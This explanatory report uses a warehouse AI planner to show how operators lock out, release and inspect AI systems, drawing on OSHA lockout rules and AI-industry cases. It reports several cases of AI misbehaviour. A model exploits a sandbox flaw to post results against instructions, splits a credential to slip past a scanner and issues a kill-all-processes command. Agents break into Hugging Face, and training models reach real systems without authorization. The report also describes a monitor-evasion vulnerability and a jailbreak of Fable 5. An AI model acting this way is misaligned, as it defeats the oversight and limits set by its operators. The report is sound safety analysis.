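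*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends written instructions for such emergencies. They should state when to switch to manual work, for example when an agent's error rate has stayed above 50% for 15 minutes, so that staff don't lose time debating the decision. They should also name backup contacts, explain how to get the necessary access, and say when to return to automatic operation. AWS warns against storing the instructions on a system that depends on the failed agents. A printed copy at the loading bay would avoid that problem.

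A backup version of the planner could handle more work than people can, but it may have the same fault. An earlier version would probably have sent boxes to the supplier's returns depot too, because the ordering program accepted any address. A model from another company would help if the usual provider withdrew its model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio recommends such alternatives in ITPro, but a different model could still misread the same quotation. A simple program could reorder boxes when stock falls below a set level and send them only to the warehouse's address. It would be less flexible but much easier to trust.

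Any backup needs its own credentials and a new fencing token, so that the planner and its replacement can't both command the robots. A person should start the backup after checking that the lock doesn't cover what the backup will do. For example, a backup program shouldn't start directing the robots while the operator still suspects an intruder.

Staff also have to rehearse the fallback. AWS recommends talking through the instructions every quarter and doing the manual work in a separate test environment twice a year. The warehouse could go further by locking the planner for an hour on a quiet morning and working without it. Different people should take part each time, in case only one of them knows how to place an order by hand. The first rehearsal might show that the loading bay's supposedly manual list of urgent deliveries comes from a spreadsheet that the planner fills in.

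## Releasing the lock and returning to service

At 20:00 the planner has been locked for almost six hours. The operator who locked it transferred her lock to a night operator and went home at 18:30. The evening technician has fitted robot 17's new axle. Lorries are due at 22:00, and the loading bay manager wants the robots moving before then. The staff have a convincing explanation for the wrong orders and a tested change to the ordering program, but somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to release the lock.

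### The rule and its exception

OSHA's lockout rule requires the employee who applied a lock to remove it. That employee knows best whether a hand or a spanner is still inside the machine. The rule also prevents anyone from giving up a colleague's protection on their behalf.

The one exception is when the lock holder isn't available. The employer may then direct someone else to remove the lock, but only under a specific procedure that it has already written down and trained people to follow. It must also be able to show that the procedure is as safe as removal by the holder. OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, a plain-language guide, calls this a "unique circumstance", so a supervisor who cuts off locks whenever a shift runs late would be misusing the exception.

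If the colleague who helped with the axle has gone home and left his lock on robot 17, the procedure for removing it must include at least the three steps in the left-hand column. The right-hand column adapts these steps to a lock that an absent remote operator has left on the planner, but this adaptation is not part of the rule.

| OSHA's step | For the colleague's lock on robot 17 | For a remote operator's lock on the planner |
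|---|---|---|
| Verify that the holder is not at the facility | Check the exit log, the aisles and the break room | Check that she has no open session or test running |
| Make all reasonable efforts to tell the holder that the lock is off | Telephone him at home | Telephone her before removing it and ask what is unfinished |
| Make sure the holder knows before resuming work there | The shift manager meets him at the door | Her next login shows a notice that she has to acknowledge |

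Without the third step, the colleague could walk in the next morning, assume his lock was still on and reach into a live robot.

A remote operator is never at the facility, so she would always satisfy the first condition if it were read literally. For her, the test should be whether she is still working on the system. OSHA's steps protect only people, but the lock on the planner also guards against a fault, so whoever removes it in her absence must also meet the release conditions in the lock record. If the record is unclear and nobody can reach her, the lock should stay on until someone has worked out why it is there.

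### Who decides under pressure to restart

A technician who removes her own lock too early may lose a hand, so she has a strong reason to be careful. The night operator runs no such risk if he releases the planner too early, and the loading bay manager keeps calling him. The warehouse could still leave the decision to him, or bring in someone else.

| Who releases | What speaks for it | How pressure gets in |
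|---|---|---|
| The lock holder | Knows why the lock exists and what is unfinished | A manager has to persuade only one tired person |
| Two people | Either can refuse | The second may sign out of trust, or answer to the same manager |
| An independent reviewer | Loses nothing if the system stays off | The company controls what the reviewer sees, and may not have to wait for the review |
| A regulator | The company can't overrule it | Companies and politicians can lobby it, and it may know less about the fault |

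A second person helps only if that person can reach a different conclusion. Suppose the night operator would wrongly approve one unsafe release in ten. If a second reviewer makes the same mistake equally often but independently, both approve an unsafe release in

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of cases. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 10%. The reviewer should therefore look at the evidence before hearing the night operator's opinion, and shouldn't be the programmer who wrote the fix.

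The review also causes an hour's delay, which costs 1,000 dollars, so it has to prevent more than that in expected loss. If a bad release would cost 30,000 dollars before anyone noticed, the review saves 9% of that, or 2,700 dollars, when the release is unsafe. It therefore pays for itself only if the chance of an unsafe release is above about 37%. But if the fault would run unnoticed for eight hours overnight and cost 240,000 dollars, a 5% chance is enough. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when nobody will be watching the system after the restart.

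AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to return a system to service. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, though a rejection may be awkward, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

Outside reviewers have gained more access to AI systems than power over their return to service. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production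 safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic has given METR, an AI evaluator, more access. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This should make it harder for the company to quietly restart a system against their advice, but a right to publish gives them less control than a right to keep the lock on would.

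Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing the length of a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and adds that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. Her approach works better if someone has written the standards down before the pressure starts. Otherwise, a competitor's next release may lead a company to end its pause before it has met reasonable standards.

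OpenAI and Anthropic have both set conditions in this way. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that its Astra model has to pass before broader internal use. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The criteria aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were.

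Releasing the planner's lock could reasonably require agreement between the night operator, who holds it, and an engineer from another of the remote centre's sites, who has no lorries waiting. They should apply the conditions the first operator wrote at 14:05. The loading bay manager can tell them what the delay costs but shouldn't have a vote.

### Why a reset must not start the machine

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, requires the reset to be a deliberate act that permits a restart but doesn't cause one. This is because someone who twists an emergency stop button back out may be finishing a repair or only checking whether the button is stuck, and the machine can't detect the difference. The machine's instructions must also tell users to inspect it before they reset it. Under an earlier edition, people could reset a stop only at the place where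 someone had triggered it, which at least brought them to the machine.

*When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, allows a reset only after someone has safely removed the danger. If the area that the stop covers isn't fully visible from the button, the designer can require a further reset somewhere else. Starting the machine then takes another deliberate act, on a control provided for that purpose. A person who has reset the wall panel in the warehouse therefore has one more chance to discover, before the restart, that someone is still in aisle six.

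Software can easily break this rule by accident. If the supervisor program is set to "keep running", it will start the planner as soon as the night operator clears the lock. The scheduled job could do the same within ten minutes. In either case, the operator restarts the planner when he thinks he is only removing an entry from a record.

The first operator set the supervisor to "keep stopped" and disabled the scheduled job before she ended the planner, and both settings should stay that way until the end of the release. The night operator clears the lock, confirms that nothing starts, tells everyone affected, starts the planner himself, and only then restores the automatic restarts. If a colleague restores them earlier to save time, clearing the lock will start the planner before anyone has given notice.

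### Checks before release

Before authorized employees remove the locks from a machine, OSHA requires them to make sure that tools and other nonessential items are out of the area, the machine's parts are intact, and people are clear. Affected employees must be told that the locks are off before anyone starts the machine. An AI system needs several more checks.

| Check | When it passes |
|---|---|
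| Cause | Staff can explain all five wrong addresses, or have blocked every way in which an unexplained one could do harm |
| Fix | The faulty quotation no longer leads to a wrong order, and correct orders still go through |
| Queued work | A person has decided what happens to each held order and waiting request |
| Credentials | The planner has new ones, each limited to one tool; the old ones still fail |
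| Machines and people | The robots are intact, the aisles are free of tools and everyone is clear |
| Notice | Technicians, the loading bay, sales staff and the remote centre know that the lock is off and what will start |

Staff should do these checks roughly in order of how long the results stay valid, starting with those that stay valid longest. An explanation of the fault will still be true tomorrow, while a review of the queue stays valid for perhaps an hour. A check that the aisles are clear may be out of date within a minute, so staff should do it immediately before the start. If the start is then delayed by 15 minutes, somebody has to check the aisles again.

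A security fix needs a harder test than replaying the original incident, because the next intruder may take different steps. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times, it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If OpenAI had only corrected the configuration error before restarting, those flaws would have remained.

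The planner has a backlog of about 360 restocking requests. The sales system has sent about 450 since 14:00, and a clerk has dealt with the 90 urgent ones. The planner should work out new orders from current stock levels rather than go through the backlog in order, because many of the requests are for shelves that staff have since refilled. Before it does, a person should search the backlog for anything that stock levels don't show, such as a special purchase for one customer. Someone also needs to decide what to do with the nine orders that the first operator took out of the queue. Staff have probably bought some of those goods manually, and some of the nine orders may carry the depot's address.

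Reissuing credentials is a chance to narrow them. The new ordering credential should have a spending limit that the supplier or the ordering program enforces. Any access the planner hasn't used for months, such as access to the supplier's billing records, doesn't need to be restored.

### How much clean running proves

After the restart, each correct order is some evidence that the planner is working properly. Suppose that its true failure rate is *p* and that each order succeeds or fails independently of the others. The probability of *n* correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 orders, that is

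0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If at least 1% of orders went wrong, staff would see 300 correct orders in a row less than 5% of the time. This is usually shortened to saying that 300 correct orders in a row put the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other numbers of orders, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of correct orders in a row.

The planner wrote 14 orders an hour in its recorded-output run, which would be 336 a day.

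| Correct orders in a row | Failure rate could still be | Wrong orders at that rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 32 a day | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day | 21 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every three days | 9 days |

A first evening without errors is therefore weak evidence that the system is reliable, and even a first day without errors is compatible with three wrong orders a day afterwards. One wrong order in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and it then takes 473 orders in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit below 1%.

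The calculation assumes that the test resembles later use, which is often the weakest part of the argument. Suppose one quotation in 200 has a confusing second address. The probability that 300 orders include no such quotation is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. The planner would then pass without meeting the situation that caused the fault. Staff should therefore add some altered quotations to the test, with the depot's address at the top, in the footer or in another language. Replaying one quotation 300 times would show only that the planner can handle that quotation.

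OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of this deliberate kind. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation where it happened and added decoys, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A model that behaved like Sol would almost never go even ten tests without trying, so the improvement is probably real. But the result doesn't show that Astra would never try in use. Even if OpenAI had run 300 such tests, Astra's true rate in the same conditions could still be close to 1%.

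Testing for rare but severe harm would take too long. To show that fewer than one robot trip in a million injures someone, the warehouse would need three million trips without an injury. If 40 robots make 20 trips an hour each, that takes more than five months of continuous running, with people walking among robots not yet shown to be safe. Protection against injuries has to come from something the planner can't override, such as each robot's own sensors and brakes.

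### Returns that a government controlled

The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. It let the model fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved in both. Before deciding, the agency published the changes it intended to require, with much of its reasoning, and took public comments. Each plane then needed the modifications, and its pilots needed new training, before an airline could carry passengers in it. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and Europe's did not clear the model until January 2021.

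Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

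The government decided when the controls ended, and Anthropic then decided how to reopen access. Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it returned to a small group of known users. Operators can stage a system's release by limiting who can use it as well as what it can do.

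Anthropic's published evidence is that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The percentage is hard to weigh because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. Supporting "more than 99%" at the usual confidence level would take about 300 attempts, all blocked. The figure shows that a known vulnerability is closed, but it covers only one technique and doesn't show how many other vulnerabilities exist. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

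Anthropic also reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That is useful outside support, but it doesn't explain why the government acted on 12 June if the old safeguards were already so strong. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Perez notes that the government never disclosed a specific national-security finding. The public therefore can't check whether the classifier removed the danger the government had in mind.

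Perez nevertheless values the episode as a structured reopening that depended on evidence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration, which suggests that negotiation mattered as well as the technical evidence. Both accounts may be right. A regulator can resist a company's commercial pressure and still have its own political reasons, so it should publish the condition for release when it orders the stop.

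### Returns that the developer decided alone

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff told it to post some results only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked one of its commands for containing a credential. The model split the credential in two, reassembled it later, and wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

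After pausing access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no figures for either claim. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. An action that does no damage only by luck shouldn't be considered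 minor for that reason, because it may succeed next time.

OpenAI made the decision itself, on evidence that outsiders can't check. In its favour, it restored only limited access, kept the monitor on, and published unflattering examples. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The procedure is weaker in letting a user release a paused session. The user wants the task finished, much as the loading bay manager wants the robots moving, and may be inclined to call the alert a false alarm. For serious alerts, a second person should have to agree to the release.

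OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in began in a test with reduced safeguards, so it doesn't show that the new monitor failed. But it does show that a release may apply only to the controls under which the model was evaluated. Evidence that a model behaves well under those controls doesn't justify running it, or a similar model, under weaker ones.

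Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks called reinforcement-learning environments. In July it reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It then paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape them. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an improved classifier. Here too the company made the decision alone, and it published its reasons and the type of safeguard, but not how many environments had returned or how often the classifier missed an attempt.

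In an earlier interruption, in April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has been tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. One modest step would be to have reviewers write down why a warning is false, in terms a colleague can check.

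OpenAI used a different order after the Hugging Face incident, giving priority to safety and alignment research when it moved paused work to more secure systems. Its largest reinforcement-learning run restarted only on 28 August, after the company introduced new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. A good general rule is to first restart the work that helps staff understand the fault, provided that this work is itself safe to run.

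### When nobody finds the cause

Some investigations never establish the cause of a fault, because the fault does not reappear or the evidence runs out. Anthropic resumed most of its training while it was still examining why its models had acted as they did. It suspected two causes: reasoning that explained away signs that the systems were real, and a readiness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Its later assessment supports some caution about relying on such a review alone, since Anthropic concedes that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

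A period without errors is least useful as evidence of a fix when the fault is rare and unexplained. Suppose the planner has sent one unexplained wrong order in about 3,000. Even if nobody had changed anything, the next 300 orders would all be correct about 90% of the time. Staff would need about 9,000 correct orders in a row, almost four weeks' worth, to have good evidence that the fault was gone. A manager who says the planner has been fine since Tuesday is probably right, but those few days are very weak evidence that the fault is fixed.

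If the staff don't know why the fault happened, they have to base the decision on containment, by working out what the fault would do if it happened again. If a check outside the planner would block the wrong order, or a person would notice it in time to cancel it, releasing the planner with that protection in place is reasonable. If a recurrence could injure someone and no independent barrier would prevent it, the system should stay locked, however long the search for the cause has lasted. Replacing the suspect part sometimes costs less than either option. For example, a robot that once swerved for no known reason can go back to its manufacturer, and the other 39 can share its work.

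If a lock is released without finding the cause of the fault, the lock record should state that the cause is unknown. Staff often write "resolved" because the form has no better option, and the next person to see the fault assumes it is new. The record should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk, who should be more senior than whoever would normally clear the lock.

In the warehouse example, the first operator listed an intruder as a possibility, and nobody can prove that there wasn't one. But the evidence she gathered points to the supplier's quotation, and the credentials are new in any case. The night operator should record this evidence and write "no sign of an intruder found" instead of "no intruder".

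### Bringing the planner back

At 20:20 the night operator and the engineer from the other site agree that the six checks can pass for a limited release. The robots were never at fault, so they can return to service before the planner regains its freedom to spend money. The 22:00 lorries will leave with the urgent deliveries on the loading bay's manual list.

| Stage | What may run | Condition for the next stage |
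|---|---|---|
| 1, from 20:30 | The planner writes routes and orders into a file; the robots stand still | In half an hour, no two routes conflict and staff would have placed every order themselves |
| 2, from 21:00 | Five robots in a closed-off area; a clerk approves each order | An hour without an unexplained stop or a corrected order |
| 3, from 22:00 | All robots except robot 17; a clerk approves each order | 300 correct orders in a row since 21:00, and a full working day of normal traffic |
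| 4, from the next evening | All 40 robots; the planner may place orders of up to 200 dollars alone, each held for 15 minutes | 3,000 more correct orders in a row; no altered quotation gets a wrong order through |
| 5, about nine days later | Everything, within the planner's normal limits | The address check stays in place permanently |

The technician keeps robot 17 out of stage 3 because it had a separate problem. Before the robot rejoins the others, she drives it by hand, first with an empty shelf and then with a loaded one, and inspects the new axle.

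At each stage, the night operator, or whoever has taken over his lock, replaces the old restriction with a narrower one, and the engineer must agree to the change. Either of them can go back without anyone's agreement. One wrong order returns the planner to the previous stage and resets the count of correct orders to zero. If a robot comes too close to a person, the technician stops all the robots and the release starts again from stage 1.

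The count also goes back to zero after any change to the planner's model, its instructions or the ordering program, because the earlier orders came from a different system. The warehouse rents its model, so it should ask the provider to keep the version fixed for those ten days, or at least to give notice of an update. Otherwise, staff could count 3,000 correct orders without realising that half came from a different model.

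Each remaining restriction needs a holder and a review time, as the original lock did. Otherwise the clerk may still be approving orders in March, after everyone has forgotten why, and will probably have stopped reading them. The supervisor program stays on "keep stopped" until stage 4. If the planner crashes overnight before then, it stays down until the night operator has found out why.

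## Testing the procedure and judging its record

Three months after the incident, the planner is back in normal service, and the remote centre asks an engineer from one of its other sites to inspect the warehouse's lockout procedure. The people who wrote the procedure are confident that it works, but they aren't the best judges, because they know what they meant by each step and will do the right thing even where the instructions are unclear. Someone who neither wrote the procedure nor uses it at this site will notice more.

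She can test the procedure and check its record without understanding the planner's model. She can give a night-shift technician the written procedure, have him lock out a robot, and note each time he has to ask a question or rely on memory. She can compare ten old entries in the lock record with logs the warehouse doesn't control, such as the supplier's. She should also make her own list of the programs running on the servers before she looks at the warehouse's list of what has to stop.

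### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to decision | From the first automatic alert to a person's decision to stop the system or let it run | Staff may count from when somebody read the alert |
| Decision to last action | From that decision to the last thing the system did, according to suppliers' and robots' logs | The planner's own log ends when the planner does and misses orders still in the queue |
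| Last action to verified lock | From that action to the end of the last check that nothing can start | A very short time may mean that staff skipped a check |
| Share of processes reached | Processes stopped, divided by all those the inspector found running | Dividing by the number on the warehouse's list hides any that the list omits |
| Locks cleared outside the rules | Starts that follow a lock without a release by someone entitled to give it | The count also falls if people stop applying locks |
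| Handovers without explicit acceptance | Changes of control with no spoken or on-screen acceptance beforehand | Nobody can check a call that the warehouse didn't record |

The times come from several computers, so the inspector should first compare their clocks and note the differences. If the clock on a supplier's server is a minute slow, an order could appear to arrive before the planner sent it.

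The original incident provides only some of these figures. The queue sent its last order by 14:03, and the operator verified the lock at 14:20, about 17 minutes later. She spent most of that time deliberately waiting for automatic restarts. Nobody noted when the unfamiliar address first appeared on her screen, so the time from alarm to decision is unknown.

Time targets should depend on how fast the harm spreads. Staff may have 15 minutes to catch an order waiting in the queue, but only a second or two when a robot is driving towards someone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule limits the time from alarm to decision. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, as Perez describes it, has developers state how long a rollback takes to reach every place where the system runs. With only a few drills and real locks a year, an average means little, so the inspector should list every recorded time and examine the longest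 most closely.

### The yearly inspection

OSHA's lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147(c)(6), requires employers to inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year. According to OSHA's tutorial, the inspector must be an authorized employee who isn't involved in the procedure being inspected. The engineer can therefore judge the software steps, but the warehouse needs someone authorized to lock out machines to judge the steps for the robots.

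The inspector looks for departures from the procedure and weaknesses in it, and the employer has to correct both. The inspector also reviews each authorized employee's responsibilities with them, which can happen in a group meeting. Where a workplace uses tags instead of locks, this review must include affected employees and cover the limits of tags. Most software locks are closer to tags than to physical locks, so the warehouse should include its remote operators in the review.

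The employer then certifies that the inspection took place, naming the machine, the date, the employees included and the inspector. The certificate doesn't have to state what the inspector found. Certificates may therefore look reassuring without showing whether the procedure works, so the warehouse would do well to add each fault and its correction to them.

OSHA requires employers to retrain people when their jobs change, when new equipment or processes bring a new hazard, when the procedure changes, or when there is reason to think someone doesn't understand or follow it. OSHA doesn't require annual retraining.

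Many employers neglect the inspection. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s Top 10* lists 345 violations of the inspection requirement among 2,177 lockout violations, or 16%, in preliminary figures for October 2024 to mid-August 2025. In North Carolina, which runs its own workplace inspections, the N.C. Department of Labor's *Top 25 Most Frequently Cited “Serious” Violations* lists 45 violations of the inspection requirement in a year, compared with 60 for the written procedures.

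### An unannounced drill

An announced inspection shows whether staff know the procedure, but they may use it differently on an ordinary morning. The inspector therefore plans a drill without telling the remote operator or the floor staff. The shift manager and one technician do know, and either can end the drill with an agreed phrase. They make sure that nobody is working on a robot and no urgent lorry is due.

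AWS recommends running full drills outside the live system. This is safer, but a test copy lacks any program that people forgot to copy. The inspector instead uses the live planner and protects the warehouse by sending the test orders to a dummy supplier. At 10:00 she makes the monitoring program report an order to an unknown address.

| Time | What happens | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The alert appears | Monitoring program's log |
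| 10:04 | The operator decides to isolate the planner | Recorded telephone call |
| 10:07 | The last test order leaves the queue | Dummy supplier's log |
| 10:08 | The operator enters the lock | Lock record |
| 10:24 | She finishes her checks and records the lock as verified | Lock record |
| 10:31 | A haulage company receives a booking to collect empty pallets | Haulage company's log |
| 10:36 | The operator revokes the credential behind the booking and adds its program to the lock | Haulage company's log and lock record |
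| 10:52 | She finishes checking again | Lock record |

According to the warehouse's records, the drill went well until 10:24. The operator decided in four minutes, what appeared to be the last action came three minutes later, and she verified the lock 17 minutes after that. But the system was still acting seven minutes after she declared it locked, so the actual time from decision to last action was 27 minutes.

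The booking came from a sub-agent that arranges pallet collections. A programmer had added it five weeks earlier, with its own credential, but hadn't put it on the list of processes to stop. The operator had stopped all six processes on the list, but seven were running, so she had reached 86% of them. Her checks couldn't reveal the mistake because she had tested only the listed processes. The inspector noticed it because she was watching the warehouse's accounts with outside companies.

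The operator followed the procedure correctly, so telling her to be more careful would achieve nothing. The warehouse should stop issuing credentials to any program that isn't on the list, and the final check should cover every outside account. AWS recommends using drill results to revise the instructions as well as to train people. Here the programmers need the training more than the operator does. The inspector should repeat the drill within a few weeks, because the correction may contain a mistake.

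After three or four unannounced drills, somebody may assume a real alarm is another drill, and this risk grows with each repetition. Staff should treat every alarm as real until someone uses the agreed phrase for a drill.

### How well industrial lockout works

The familiar figures for lives saved by lockout appear to be forecasts. *By the numbers seven statistics on lockout tagout*, a page from the training company SafetyNow, cites an OSHA estimate that lockout prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. In 1989, before the lockout rule took effect, OSHA predicted that it would prevent about 122 deaths a year, so the newer figure probably repeats that prediction.

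*Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007) compared the prediction with US death rates from 1980 to 2001. No cause-of-death code identifies lockout accidents, so the study used all machinery deaths in manufacturing. Earlier research attributed between 43% and 76% of such deaths to a failure to control energy. The death rate hardly changed in the 1980s and fell by about 4.6% a year after the US lockout rule took effect in 1990. But machinery deaths in construction, which the rule doesn't cover, fell almost as fast.

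After adjusting for the economy, the workforce and the general trend, the researchers estimated the rule's effect as seven more deaths a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 fewer deaths to 35 more, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. OSHA's forecast implied 64 to 113 fewer deaths a year, a larger reduction than even the favourable end of the interval. However, the researchers put their chance of detecting an effect of that size at only 50% to 80%.

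Bulzacchelli and colleagues suggest that some employers already locked out machines before 1990 and that others ignored the rule afterwards, so their study doesn't show that lockout is useless. OSHA's own review offered weaker evidence for the rule. One study of the car industry covered only the years after 1990, and another gave lockout deaths in the steel industry only as a share of all deaths.

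Citations partly support the idea that many employers ignored the rule. The rule was the fourth most cited OSHA standard in the 2025 fiscal year, with 2,562 violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025*. In the preliminary figures, 675 violations concerned written procedures and 422 concerned training, but only 152 concerned the steps for applying a lock. An inspector can find that a document is missing on any visit, but has to arrive during a repair to see someone skip a lock. The counts also depend on how many workplaces OSHA visits, so they don't show what proportion of employers comply.

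Fatal accidents show more directly where the procedure failed. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reviews OSHA's summaries of 592 accidents that killed 624 people between 1984 and 1997.

| What went wrong | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to lock out the machine | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably nobody tried | 55 | 9.3% |
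| Someone tried but made a mistake | 31 | 5.2% |
| Workers followed a procedure, but equipment failed | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear from the summary | 151 | 25.5% |

In one of these accidents, a man was cleaning the inside of a blender when a supervisor started it from a remote control panel. The supervisor couldn't see him and wrongly assumed that a switch on the blender was open. The remote operator made a similar mistake with robot 17. A South Korean study, *Mechanisms Analysis for Fatal Accident Types Caused by Multiple Processes*, also describes workers who died because a colleague started a machine during maintenance, sometimes after a misunderstanding.

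The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research agency, sorted 152 deaths by the step workers had missed. In 82% of cases they hadn't fully cut off or released the energy. In 11% they had cut it off but not locked it, and in 7% they hadn't checked the result. EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Safety Management* gives a later count of 185 deaths over 25 years, of which 77% involved a failure to cut off energy and 17% a missing lock.

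Bulzacchelli and colleagues conclude that lockout prevents deaths when workers use it properly, because few deaths followed an attempted lockout. This is very likely true, since a machine without energy can't start, but the size of the benefit can't be calculated from their figures. They counted 403 accidents in which workers definitely or probably didn't try to lock out the machine and 38 in which they did, but nobody counted the jobs that ended safely. If workers tried to lock out the machine in half of all jobs, not trying was about 11 times as dangerous as trying. If they tried in only a tenth of jobs, the two risks were nearly equal.

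These deaths suggest one more measure for the warehouse, the share of repairs that staff do without any lock. A drill can't measure this, because it begins with an alarm that prompts people to use the procedure. The inspector can compare the robots' fault logs with the lock record. If technicians cleared 60 jams in a month and the record contains 45 locks, they cleared at least 15 without one.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

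Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, to study what happens when an AI system causes harm. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He developed his questions on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions independently for the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements under rules he had set in advance and decided the hard cases himself. He then removed 187 cases in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

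In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the harm was already over, so Perez counted it as a case with no stop.

Companies made 76 of the 241 stops by withdrawing their own systems. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

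For the other 972 incidents, Perez recorded what would have made a stop possible:

| What was missing | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing; someone could have stopped the system but didn't | 340 |
| The legal or institutional authority to use a technical means that existed | 506 |
| The technical means | 126 |

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means was missing in 30 of 35 agentic cases and in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm. The warehouse's system is agentic and can hurt people, so this pattern is more relevant to it. But only six of the 30 agentic cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence about systems like the planner.

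The database also contains only two systems that resisted a stop. A Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Perez's data end before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

The 80% figure applies only to incidents in the database, which contains harms that became public and would seldom include a fault that somebody stopped quietly. Nobody knows what share of all faults go unstopped, but it would be under 10% if operators had stopped another 9,000 without any publicity.

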